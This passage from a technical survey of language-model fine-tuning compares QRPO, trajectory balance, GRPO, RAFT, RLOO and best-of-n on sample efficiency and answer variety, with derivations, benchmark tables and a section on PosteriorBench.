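Matrenok and colleagues instead change the reward so that Z has a simple formula. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it depends only on how the rewards are distributed. Estimating Z from samples can be impractical. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate takes about exp(100) samples, or 10^43. The rule from Chatterjee and Diaconis gives exp(50), or about 5 × 10^21, which is still too many.

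Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces the reward with the quantile F(y), the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. The normalising constant is then

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

for every prompt. QRPO minimises the squared error

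( F(y) − β log Z − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) )²

and can learn from one response at a time. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so only responses in the top 23% should become more likely than they were under the reference model. The best should become about ten times as likely, and a median response about a fifteenth as likely.

This target differs from the one for the original reward. Gui and colleagues found that it has the highest win rate against the reference model for a given KL divergence from it. With β = 0.1, the win rate is 90% and the KL divergence is 1.30 nats, almost the same as for best-of-9. Using the logarithm of the quantile as the reward instead gives Z = β/(β + 1), which equals 1/n, the correct value for best-of-n, when β = 1/(n − 1). Matrenok and colleagues found in early experiments that the logarithm worked slightly worse.

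Quantiles are not uniformly distributed when rewards are yes/no, so another version of the method estimates Z by counting how often each reward occurs. The quantile is a poor reward in this case. If the reference model is correct with probability A, every correct response has a quantile of 1 and every wrong one has a quantile of 1 − A, so they differ by only A. At β = 0.1, the target distribution raises the probability of a correct response relative to a wrong one by a factor of 148 when A is 50%, but by only 1.1 when A is 1%. The original reward would give a factor of about 22,000 in both cases.

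Estimating the quantile F(y) takes far fewer samples than estimating Z. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With one reference response, the estimated quantile is always 0 or 1, but such estimates are right on average, and minimising a squared error fits their average. When the training responses came from the reference model, more reference samples steadily improved the results. When they came from a stronger model, one to three reference samples were enough, because most of the training responses scored higher than nearly everything the reference model produced.

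The main experiments trained 225 models with each method. The first four result columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback are the training datasets. The last column gives the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses average log probability per token.

| | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
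|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

QRPO was first or tied for first in every column, although SimPO was usually close behind on chat. The comparison with REBEL doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing Z, because REBEL used the original rewards and QRPO used quantiles. DPO and SimPO learned to associate longer responses with higher reward, while QRPO and REBEL showed little of this bias. All four methods relied on a reward model that its developers had trained to resist the bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting its scores into preferences brought it back. They did not compare QRPO with PPO or GRPO.

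### The same gradient as KL-regularised policy gradient

The squared loss looks quite different from a policy gradient, and Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as a shift from maximising reward to matching a distribution. But if the samples come from the model itself, the two approaches have the same expected gradient. Take the trajectory-balance loss for one prompt, draw y from the current model, and treat the drawn responses as fixed data when differentiating. The average gradient is

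2 E_π[ ( log Ẑ + log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ) ∇ log π(y) ]

Substituting the formula for the target turns the expression in brackets into log( π(y)/target(y) ) + log Ẑ − log Z. The last two terms are the same for every response. They drop out because

E_π[ ∇ log π(y) ] = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

What remains is

2 E_π[ log( π(y)/target(y) ) ∇ log π(y) ] = 2 ∇ KL(π || target) = −(2/β) ∇J(π)

A gradient step that reduces the loss therefore moves the model in the direction that increases J, the objective of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues prove the first equality to justify their loss. Matrenok and colleagues make the same observation about QRPO with fresh samples, where β log Z acts as a policy-gradient baseline.

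If log Ẑ is the group average, it depends slightly on the response being weighted, which multiplies the expected gradient by (K − 1)/K for a group of K responses but leaves its direction unchanged. In the five-response example, subtracting the average of 2.83 from each v gives the same weights that the KL-penalised policy gradient had in the comparison with DPG.

The derivation also explains why random numbers could replace FlowRL's network. With fresh samples, any value of log Ẑ that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a bad value only adds noise. The squared loss therefore has no built-in tendency to preserve variety. Like the reverse KL, it responds weakly to missing answers, whereas α-DPG with a low α has a different gradient even on fresh samples.

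### What can still make the methods differ

The equivalence fails when the samples are old, because they come from a different distribution than the current policy. The average of ∇ log π(y) is then no longer zero, and errors in log Ẑ matter. An estimate that is too high makes every sampled response less likely, regardless of its reward. But the squared loss still reaches zero only at the target, as long as the samples can include every response. It can therefore learn from old data without the importance weights a policy gradient would need.

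Bartoldson and colleagues use this property to generate responses on some GPUs while another GPU trains on a store of earlier ones. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and varied the chance that a training prompt used recent responses instead of ones chosen by reward. The win rate was 67% at a 40% chance, 82% at 50%, and 80% at 60%. The loss can tolerate old samples, but it seems to need a good supply of recent ones. FlowRL was more sensitive to old samples, and removing its importance weights reduced the 7B model's accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%, even though clipping keeps those weights close to 1.

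Length normalisation changes the target itself. If the loss divides log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) by the response's length |y|, it is zero when

log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = |y| ( r(y)/β − log Ẑ )

Liu and colleagues point out that if all responses have the same length L, this is the KL-regularised target with β/L in place of β. For 1,000-token responses, GFlowRL's β of 0.125 becomes 0.000125, so the KL penalty almost disappears. Raising a response's log-probability 10 nats above the reference model's changes the term inside the square by only 0.01, while the difference between a right and a wrong answer changes it by 8. On fresh samples, the update is therefore close to a policy gradient with no KL penalty, which makes it hard to attribute FlowRL's and GFlowRL's gains over GRPO to distribution matching.

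The formula also favours longer correct responses. This effect can be large on hard prompts, although Liu and colleagues consider it mild because lengths vary little within a group. Suppose that half of the reference model's correct responses have 1,000 tokens and half have 2,000. The filtered model keeps them equally common. Under the length-normalised target, the longer ones make up 61% of responses if the reference model is right half the time, and 93% if it is right 1% of the time.

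Clipping can remove even more of the original loss. GFlowRL limits the difference between log Ẑ and v(y) before each update, with separate limits for positive and negative values. If these limits are the clip settings of 0.2 and 0.28 that the paper lists, almost every response in a group with both right and wrong answers would exceed them, since with 16 responses and β = 0.125 the smallest difference due to reward is 0.5. All correct responses would then be pushed up equally and all wrong ones pushed down equally, however likely they already were. This would also explain why accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as β varied from 0.067 to 1. Liu and colleagues say that the unequal limits leave more room for raising probabilities than for lowering them, but in their formula the looser limit applies to responses that are already too likely, which leaves more room for lowering probabilities.

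The choice of β can matter more than the choice of loss. In FlowRL, standardising the rewards of eight responses and dividing by β puts right answers roughly 30 to 45 nats above wrong ones, so the target is nearly the filtered model even without length normalisation. QRPO's best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where only the top 0.24% of the reference model's responses should become more likely. At such a low β, most updates make the sampled responses less likely, and the loss does not control where the lost probability goes. Matrenok and colleagues saw models trained this way improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. At β = 0.1, the better responses in their data became more likely and the worse ones less likely, as intended.

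## Do these methods need fewer samples than PPO?

Papers use "sample efficiency" to refer to at least four quantities: responses generated in training, rewards or human labels used, gradient steps taken, and generations needed per answer after training. Best-of-n sampling uses its computation when the model answers prompts, while PPO, GRPO and fine-tuning on selected samples use most of theirs in training. WIND's speed-up came mainly from generating fewer responses in training, so it does not change the computation needed to use the model.

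Two training methods can generate the same number of responses but differ in how many gradient steps they take and how many tokens they train on. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on 100 problems of mixed difficulty, with 19,200 generated responses for each method. Fine-tuning used only the 7,961 distinct correct responses and took 1,992 gradient steps over 15.9 million tokens. GRPO used every response once and took 300 steps over 23.0 million tokens. On a set of easy problems, fine-tuning used more tokens than GRPO (47.2 million versus 12.4 million) because more of the responses were correct.

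All of these methods often need the same number of human labels, because they can share one reward model. That number has a lower limit, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

### When training pays for itself

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* that PPO reached its best accuracy on school mathematics after generating about 60,000 responses and training on each one four times. We can measure the compute this took in forward passes, where one pass runs the model once over a whole response. Generating a response takes one pass, computing its probability under the reference model takes another, and training on it takes about three each time, because a backward pass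 uses about twice as much compute as a forward pass. That makes about 14 passes per response, or 840,000 in total.

For each answer, best-of-16 takes 16 passes to generate responses and another 16 to score them, if the reward model is as large as the language model. This is 31 more than a PPO-trained model needs, so PPO takes less total compute after about 27,000 answers. A service that answers a million questions a day would reach that number in about 40 minutes. For someone who needs only 500 answers, PPO would take more than 50 times as much compute as best-of-16. Generating text uses a GPU less efficiently than scoring finished text or training on it, so in practice the threshold should be somewhat lower than 27,000.

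This calculation assumes both methods give equally good answers, which they may not. In the same experiments, PPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to between 43% and 46% with one answer per question. Using a learned reward model to choose among 96 answers gave 54% without PPO and up to 59% after it. Combining the two methods may therefore be worthwhile when there is enough compute.

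### KL divergence is a different budget

Many papers compare how far each method moves from the reference model for a given reward, rather than how many samples it needs. Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with best-of-n and with PPO, and found that PPO moved much further from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, for the same improvement. PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

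The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, and adding one increased the learned reward at a given KL. Best-of-n comes close to the largest possible gain at its KL when rewards are normally distributed. The experiment therefore compared a nearly optimal method with one that was not trained to keep KL low.

A method can use less KL without needing fewer samples. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 responses per prompt to reach a KL of about 10 nats with best-of-n, and each further nat multiplies that number by 2.7. They also warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without any benefit, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on its behaviour.

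### Expert iteration and RAFT against policy gradients in 2024

Havrilla and colleagues compared PPO with expert iteration, their name for the loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round, expert iteration drew 96 responses to every training question, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on them. When worked solutions were available for initial training, the two models reached 48% and 53% on GSM8K with expert iteration, and 46% and 51% in the best PPO runs. Expert iteration generated about ten times as many responses as PPO, but both methods took about a day to train because PPO needs more memory, so it had to use smaller batches and generate responses more slowly.

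Much of the tenfold difference arose because expert iteration drew more responses than it needed. In a test without worked solutions, drawing four responses per question instead of 96 reduced its total to about the same as PPO's and lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that the two methods have the same sample complexity here. But PPO was already one point more accurate than expert iteration with 96 draws, so it would be ahead by a few points at equal sample counts. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration needed more responses than PPO but reached much higher accuracy (58% and 69%, compared with 44% and 51%).

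They suspect the methods came out so close because neither explored much beyond what the pre-trained model could already do. They also had a reliable checker, and they note that PPO had done better than such loops in earlier work that used learned rewards.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) used learned rewards, and in its experiments PPO did worse than RAFT. The best method was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO. RLOO draws k responses per prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. RAFT drew the same number per prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's response to one from the dataset.

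| | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

RLOO with two responses per prompt had a higher win rate than RAFT with four in two of the three columns, and its reward during training was about as high or higher in all three. It therefore needed about half as many responses. With two responses, RLOO makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to the difference between their rewards, so a pair with nearly equal rewards has almost no effect. RAFT trains on the highest-reward response with full weight, even if its reward is only slightly higher, and discards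 the others.

The comparison with PPO is less convincing. In the dialogue experiment with Llama, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 62.4 for RAFT with k = 4, which suggests something went wrong in that run. Ahmadian and colleagues plotted reward against the total number of responses only for RLOO and RAFT, so their results don't show how many responses PPO would need to reach the same reward.

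### Fresh samples matter more than the algorithm

Xiong and colleagues ran a closer comparison in 2025, in which RAFT and GRPO each drew four responses per problem from the current model, for 1,024 mathematics problems at each iteration. They tuned each method separately, and the table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Iterative DPO repeatedly applies DPO to new samples. RAFT++ adds PPO's clipping and importance weights to RAFT, to correct for changes in the model since it generated the batch, but still trains only on the best responses.

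| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT beat iterative DPO and finished just behind PPO, while RAFT++ beat PPO on both models and almost matched GRPO. Whether RAFT++ or GRPO needs fewer samples depends on the budget, because RAFT++ learned faster at first but slowed noticeably after about 100 iterations, or 410,000 responses, and GRPO eventually overtook it.

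The slowdown came as the model's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are, levelled off at a low value. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. Xiong and colleagues argue that training only on correct responses left the model with too few lines of reasoning to discover better ones. When they loosened the clipping limit on probability increases for the Llama model, entropy stayed steadier and RAFT++ did better late in training.

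They also tested which wrong responses hurt training. Their REINFORCE baseline gives a correct response a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. If all four responses to a prompt are wrong, it lowers the probability of all of them without indicating what should replace them. Removing such prompts improved the training reward more than any other single change, while removing prompts with only correct responses helped little. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

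Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts with only wrong responses. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that subtracting the group's average reward, which also gives every response to such a prompt a weight of zero, did not improve the reward. There is good evidence that these prompts harm plain REINFORCE, but weaker evidence that ignoring them explains GRPO's lead.

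Chaudhry found a much larger gap when all the fine-tuning data came from a single round of sampling from the reference model. The model had to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and answer with a single number. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 67.3% before training. With 19,200 responses each, GRPO reached 78.8% on the mixed problems and fine-tuning reached 69.6%. On the easy problems, GRPO led by 8.4 points. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each fine-tuning dataset but only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of the fine-tuning runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

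Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The GRPO-trained model solved 58% of them after training on the mixed set, compared with 29% for the original model and at most 30% for any model fine-tuned on a single round of samples. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in the mixed fine-tuning data were for hard problems. Chaudhry kept every distinct correct response, and a per-problem cap like the one in ReST-EM might have helped.

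Drawing new samples from the improved model also narrowed the gap. On a subset of 73 problems that the original model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of that gap with fewer responses than GRPO used. RAFT++, which draws new samples at every iteration, almost matched GRPO in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues. The tasks and models differed, but the results suggest that much of the apparent advantage of policy gradients comes from fresh samples. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 2% to 20%, 192 draws give about 38 correct responses instead of about four.

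### Choosing before a response is complete

Best-of-n can also be modified to need less compute to generate a response. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a "prefix scorer", a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Their blockwise version of best-of-n generates several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats this until the response ends. The language model stays unchanged, and users can start reading after the first block.

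With four continuations per block and eight blocks, the procedure generates as much text as four full responses but makes eight choices. Each choice moves the output at most 0.64 nats from the reference model, so the whole response can move up to 5.1 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 440 responses to move that far. The saving in practice is smaller, partly because the scorer's predictions are imperfect. Mudgal and colleagues report the same reward as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples. Beirami and colleagues also give a tenfold saving for similar trade-offs between reward and KL, but the two papers share an author.

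If two continuations per block could replace best-of-16 in the break-even example, the extra compute per answer would fall from 31 passes to about three. PPO would then break even after about 280,000 answers instead of 27,000. This estimate leaves out training the scorer, which requires a set of responses with known rewards.

### PosteriorBench

The studies above measure how well a model scores. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) instead measures how closely a model matches a target distribution and the resources needed to achieve that match. The benchmark is meant to help safety researchers study rare behaviours without generating huge numbers of responses. Its target is the filtered model, except that the filter keeps responses that show a particular behaviour instead of correct ones.

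Xun and colleagues sampled one billion responses of at most 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, with 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts. They used simple text rules to check for seven behaviours, including profanity, Chinese characters, mentions of goblins, and a word repeated three times in a row. They then made 21 tasks, each pairing one prompt with one behaviour. Across the tasks, the share of responses that show the behaviour ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. These responses are exact samples from the target, so the benchmark can measure forward KL reliably. Earlier papers often estimated forward KL from the trained model's own samples, which can miss whole regions of the target.

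For each task, a method has to build a sampler that shows the behaviour at least 10% of the time and uses at most twice as much compute per response as the original model. The benchmark then compares the sampler's successful responses with the target by forward and reverse KL. A sampler that misses the 10% threshold gets the same very poor score as one that always repeats a single response. The benchmark measures the compute used to build the sampler by counting inferences. Generating a response, computing its probability and computing a gradient on it each count as one.

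Two methods needed no training: system prompts, most of them written by another language model, and steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Both stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, still far from the target. Fine-tuning on exact samples kept improving and caught up with them after about a million inferences. Xun and colleagues also tested earlier training methods, namely GDC, DPG with forward KL and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, GFlowNet fine-tuning, and the learned twists of Zhao and colleagues. None was more efficient than fine-tuning on exact samples. At about 500,000 inferences, fine-tuning on exact samples had an average forward KL of 10.0 nats and a reverse KL of 17.2, compared with 13.5 and 20.5 for GFlowNet fine-tuning and 36.4 and 68.1 for DPG with forward KL.

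The earlier methods are meant to save computation by sampling from the model being trained, which should show the behaviour more often as it improves. But they can't learn anything about the behaviour until it appears in a sample. At about 500,000 inferences, all their failed runs were on tasks with rates below 1 in 100, and most were on tasks with rates below 1 in 10,000. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% turned few of these failures into successes, except with forward-KL DPG, because most of the failing samplers hardly ever showed the behaviour.

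Fine-tuning on exact samples also took many inferences. In one task, the model had to explain the phrase "get sandbagged", and it used profanity in about 1 response in 18,000. After 3.7 million inferences, the fine-tuned model had a forward KL of 3.1 nats and a reverse KL of 4.3. We calculate that rejection sampling would have found about 208 exact samples with the same number of inferences, so the training isn't worthwhile for someone who needs fewer than that.

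Blending a sampler's next-token predictions with the original model's brought the sampler closer to the target for every method tested this way. This suggests that many of the samplers favour the behaviour too strongly.

Responses of 50 tokens are much shorter than the reasoning of current models, and KL adds up over tokens. In two more tests, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens and a language model as the judge, every method did worse, and fine-tuning on exact samples was not yet effective within its budget. The tests on larger models (27 and 31 billion parameters) covered only the methods without training, which again ended far from the target.

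The yes/no labels also don't show how close a failed response came. Xun and colleagues chose them because most unwanted behaviours either happen or don't. However, several of the earlier methods had used graded scores, which can guide training before the first success. The benchmark therefore can't show how those methods would perform with a learned reward model. Xun and colleagues did not test PPO. It would face the same shortage of successes with yes/no labels, but we don't know whether it would need more or fewer inferences than the other methods.

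### Which method is cheapest?

Whether these methods need fewer samples than PPO depends first on how often the reference model succeeds. If it is right half the time, getting a correct sample takes two draws on average, and there is little evidence that PPO needs fewer samples than a well-run fine-tuning loop. If it succeeds on a few per cent of draws, methods that keep sampling from the improving model have an advantage, whether they use a policy gradient or a filter. If it succeeds once in 1,000 draws, a GRPO group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time, and a filter is no more likely to find one in the same number of draws. The developer would then do better to raise the success rate first, for example with easier problems or solutions from a stronger model.

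For a small number of answers, best-of-n or rejection sampling usually takes the least compute because it requires no training. For a busy service, even an inefficient training run can, within days, save as much compute as it used.

The time needed to compute a reward also matters. If a checker takes a fraction of a second, discarding responses, as RAFT does, wastes little more than the computation used to generate them. If each check is a ten-minute software test, scoring 19,200 responses takes 3,200 machine-hours, and it makes sense to learn from every score, as RLOO does, or to reuse old responses, as trajectory balance allows. Best-of-n is poorly suited to regular use with slow rewards because it must score n new responses for every answer.

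## Do these methods keep answers more varied than PPO does?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often give less varied answers than their reference models. GX-Chen and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2023), among other studies, as evidence that this training improves quality but reduces variety. Replacing PPO helps only if PPO causes the loss of variety. The target distribution may itself be narrow, in which case any method that reaches it will give narrow answers. Or the target may be broad but impossible for the network to represent, and the divergence that training minimises may only lightly penalise leaving responses out. Training can also miss the best distribution the network could represent, by stopping too early or by raising the probability of common answers too fast.

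### Measuring variety

Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's responses. It is zero for a model that always gives the same response and log m for one that gives m responses equally often. It also falls when a model stops giving wrong answers. In the five-response example, it drops from 1.57 nats for the reference model to 1.05 for the filtered model, although the correct responses keep the same proportions relative to one another.

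Counting distinct correct solutions avoids this problem, but someone has to decide when two solutions are the same. Ten draws from the filtered model contain an average of 2.9 of the three correct responses, compared with 1.8 for the model that gives response 2 in 80% of draws.

Many papers report pass@k at a large k instead. For a single problem, pass@k depends only on how often the model is correct, so a model that repeats one correct proof scores 100%. The average over many problems falls when the model settles on wrong answers to some of them. A pass@k below the reference model's is therefore good evidence of lost variety, but a high pass@k doesn't show that the solutions differ.

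### When the target is narrow

Dividing the target's formula for one response by its formula for another removes the normalising constant:

log( target(y₁)/target(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

GX-Chen and colleagues show how narrow the KL-regularised target can be. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the target makes the higher-reward response exp(100) times as likely as the other, or more than 2.6 × 10^43 times. A learned reward model can easily give two equally good answers scores that differ by 0.1, and a policy that matched the target would then almost never give the lower-scored one.

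A larger β raises the target probability of a common response with a lower reward relative to a rare one with a higher reward. In one of their simulations, the reference model gives the first of two good responses a log probability of −4.05 and the second −5.95, and the rewards are 0.75 and 1. The two have equal target probabilities at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. At β = 0.01, the second is about 10^10 times as likely as the first.

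With a yes/no reward, the target keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model at every β, so a correct answer that is 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer. Rejection sampling, best-of-n with random tie-breaking, and fine-tuning on all correct samples also keep these proportions. None of them adds variety if the reference model strongly prefers one solution.

Best-of-n rules out total collapse on long text, because it makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model. If no response has a reference probability above one in a million, two answers from best-of-64 are identical at most 64 times in a million. PPO has no such cap, and when Khalifa and colleagues trained a model with it, the model mostly repeated two sentences. But best-of-n can narrow style or opinion. If 5% of the reference model's responses are in a style that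 the reward model always prefers, best-of-64 returns that style 96% of the time.

### Flattening the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to correct the reward with a method called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). It sets a threshold for good responses and picks an anchor z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

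and the others keep their original rewards. The bonus for rare responses cancels π_ref(y) in the target, so all good responses become equally likely. In the five-response example with β = 0.25, the rewards of the three correct responses become 1.20, 1 and 1.05. Their target probabilities change from 0.196, 0.432 and 0.354 to 0.329 each. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from the current batch of samples.

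In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to give a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. With ordinary KL-regularised training, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and were still correct.

The second test used Qwen3-1.7B, trained on chat prompts with a learned reward model. The table gives scores from that reward model and a different one, followed by three measures of variety. "Distinct answers" counts answers that differ in substance.

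| | Training reward | Other reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

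MARA with a forward-KL penalty gave 0.74 more distinct answers than RLOO, about twice the standard error of the difference. With a reverse-KL penalty, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Variety of meaning fell in every trained model, including those trained with MARA. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-reward molecules than the usual method, but these molecules were no more varied in structure.

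A flat target also has a drawback on long text. If a checker reads only the final answer, a clear solution gets the same target probability as a copy with ten random tokens inserted. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^50 such insertions, so cluttered solutions would have nearly all of the probability under the exact target. The model learns only from responses it samples, and the good scores from the second reward model suggest that it stayed well away from this extreme. MARA may therefore work on long text only if training never reaches the target.

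### When the network can't represent the target

Dymetman assumes the opposite, that the target is good but the network cannot match it. To match the filtered model, a network has to estimate at every token how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. Memorising one correct answer is much easier. When β is small, accuracy dominates the objective, so the best model the network can represent may be one that repeats a few answers.

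He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in about 35% of the reference model's output. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when it chooses the last. It can be reliably correct only by following predictable patterns, such as repeating one token. The table shows the result of maximising J exactly, starting from the reference model.

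| β | Entropy, in nats | Share of the sequence 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and spreads its probability over nine sequences. Measured by forward KL, the model trained at small β is 6.3 nats away from it, while the best model of the same limited kind is only 1.0 nats away. But that closer model preserves variety by also giving probability to many wrong answers, so it is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model.

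Dymetman presents collapse at small β as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. A modern language model conditions on the whole preceding text, so it doesn't have the toy model's limitation. Nobody knows how far such models fall short of the filtered model on real tasks.

Dymetman and GX-Chen and colleagues agree that a model can lose variety by succeeding at its objective, and that lowering β does not restore it. Both recommend choosing the target distribution explicitly, but they disagree about whether it should be the filtered model. Dymetman wants to preserve the filtered model's relative probabilities, while GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, makes them equal.

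GX-Chen and colleagues and Dymetman also differ on how much the choice of divergence matters. GX-Chen and colleagues fitted models to a target with two peaks. When the model was a single bell curve, it settled on one peak under reverse KL and spread across both under forward KL. When the model could set each probability separately, it recovered both peaks under either divergence. They consider large language models flexible in this way, so they expect the target to matter more than the divergence. Dymetman's argument holds only if the network is too limited to match the target.

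### When training favours common answers

Training can also lose variety that both the target and the network allow. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model with a separate adjustable score for each response. When training follows the gradient of the average reward, the logarithm of the ratio between two responses changes at the rate

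π(y₁) a(y₁) − π(y₂) a(y₂)

where a(y) is the reward of y minus the current average. Two correct responses have the same a, which is positive as long as the model still makes mistakes. The more common one therefore pulls ahead, although their rewards are equal.

In the five-response example, a policy that starts at the reference model and follows this rule reaches 98% accuracy with probabilities of 70% on response 2, 22% on response 3 and 5% on response 1. The KL-regularised target with β = 0.25 is also correct 98% of the time, but it gives these responses 43%, 35% and 20%, respectively. A real network shares its parameters among responses, so it would follow the rule only loosely.

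This helps explain the test with the numbers 1 and 2. Equal rewards should preserve the base model's proportions, but at least one plain run seems to have settled on 2, the less likely number, which a narrow target can't produce. Once every response in a group is the same correct answer, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the reward can't bring the other answer back.

A KL penalty changes the objective and gives it an optimum that includes every correct answer. Sinha and colleagues consider the collapse inevitable whatever the exploration strategy or KL penalty, which is therefore too strong a claim about the penalty. Training may still fail to reach that optimum. When Dymetman let his toy model see all the earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model, training at small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, so the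 result depends on where training starts as well as on the objective.

To make the model produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. They tested this remedy on grids with several equally good regions. In two dimensions, it reduced the distance from the desired distribution to 0.003, compared with 0.028 for both GRPO and FlowRL. In four dimensions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

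FlowRL's failure is unsurprising because, on fresh samples, the expected gradient of its loss is the same as that of a policy gradient. The remedy also requires telling when two outcomes are the same, which is easy for squares on a grid but hard for essays.

### Two different uses of forward KL

Forward KL can be used in training as a penalty on the reward or as a loss for fitting a target distribution. The penalty subtracts β KL(π_ref || π) from the average reward, which discourages the model from dropping any answer the reference model produces, including wrong ones. Fitting a target minimises KL(target || π), which is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of the penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target, so results about one use may not apply to the other.

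A forward-KL penalty makes the optimum less sensitive to small differences in reward than a reverse-KL penalty does. For two responses that start out equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.001, the optimum makes the better one about 200 times as likely as the other under forward KL, compared with 10^43 times under reverse KL. But both penalties leave the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged.

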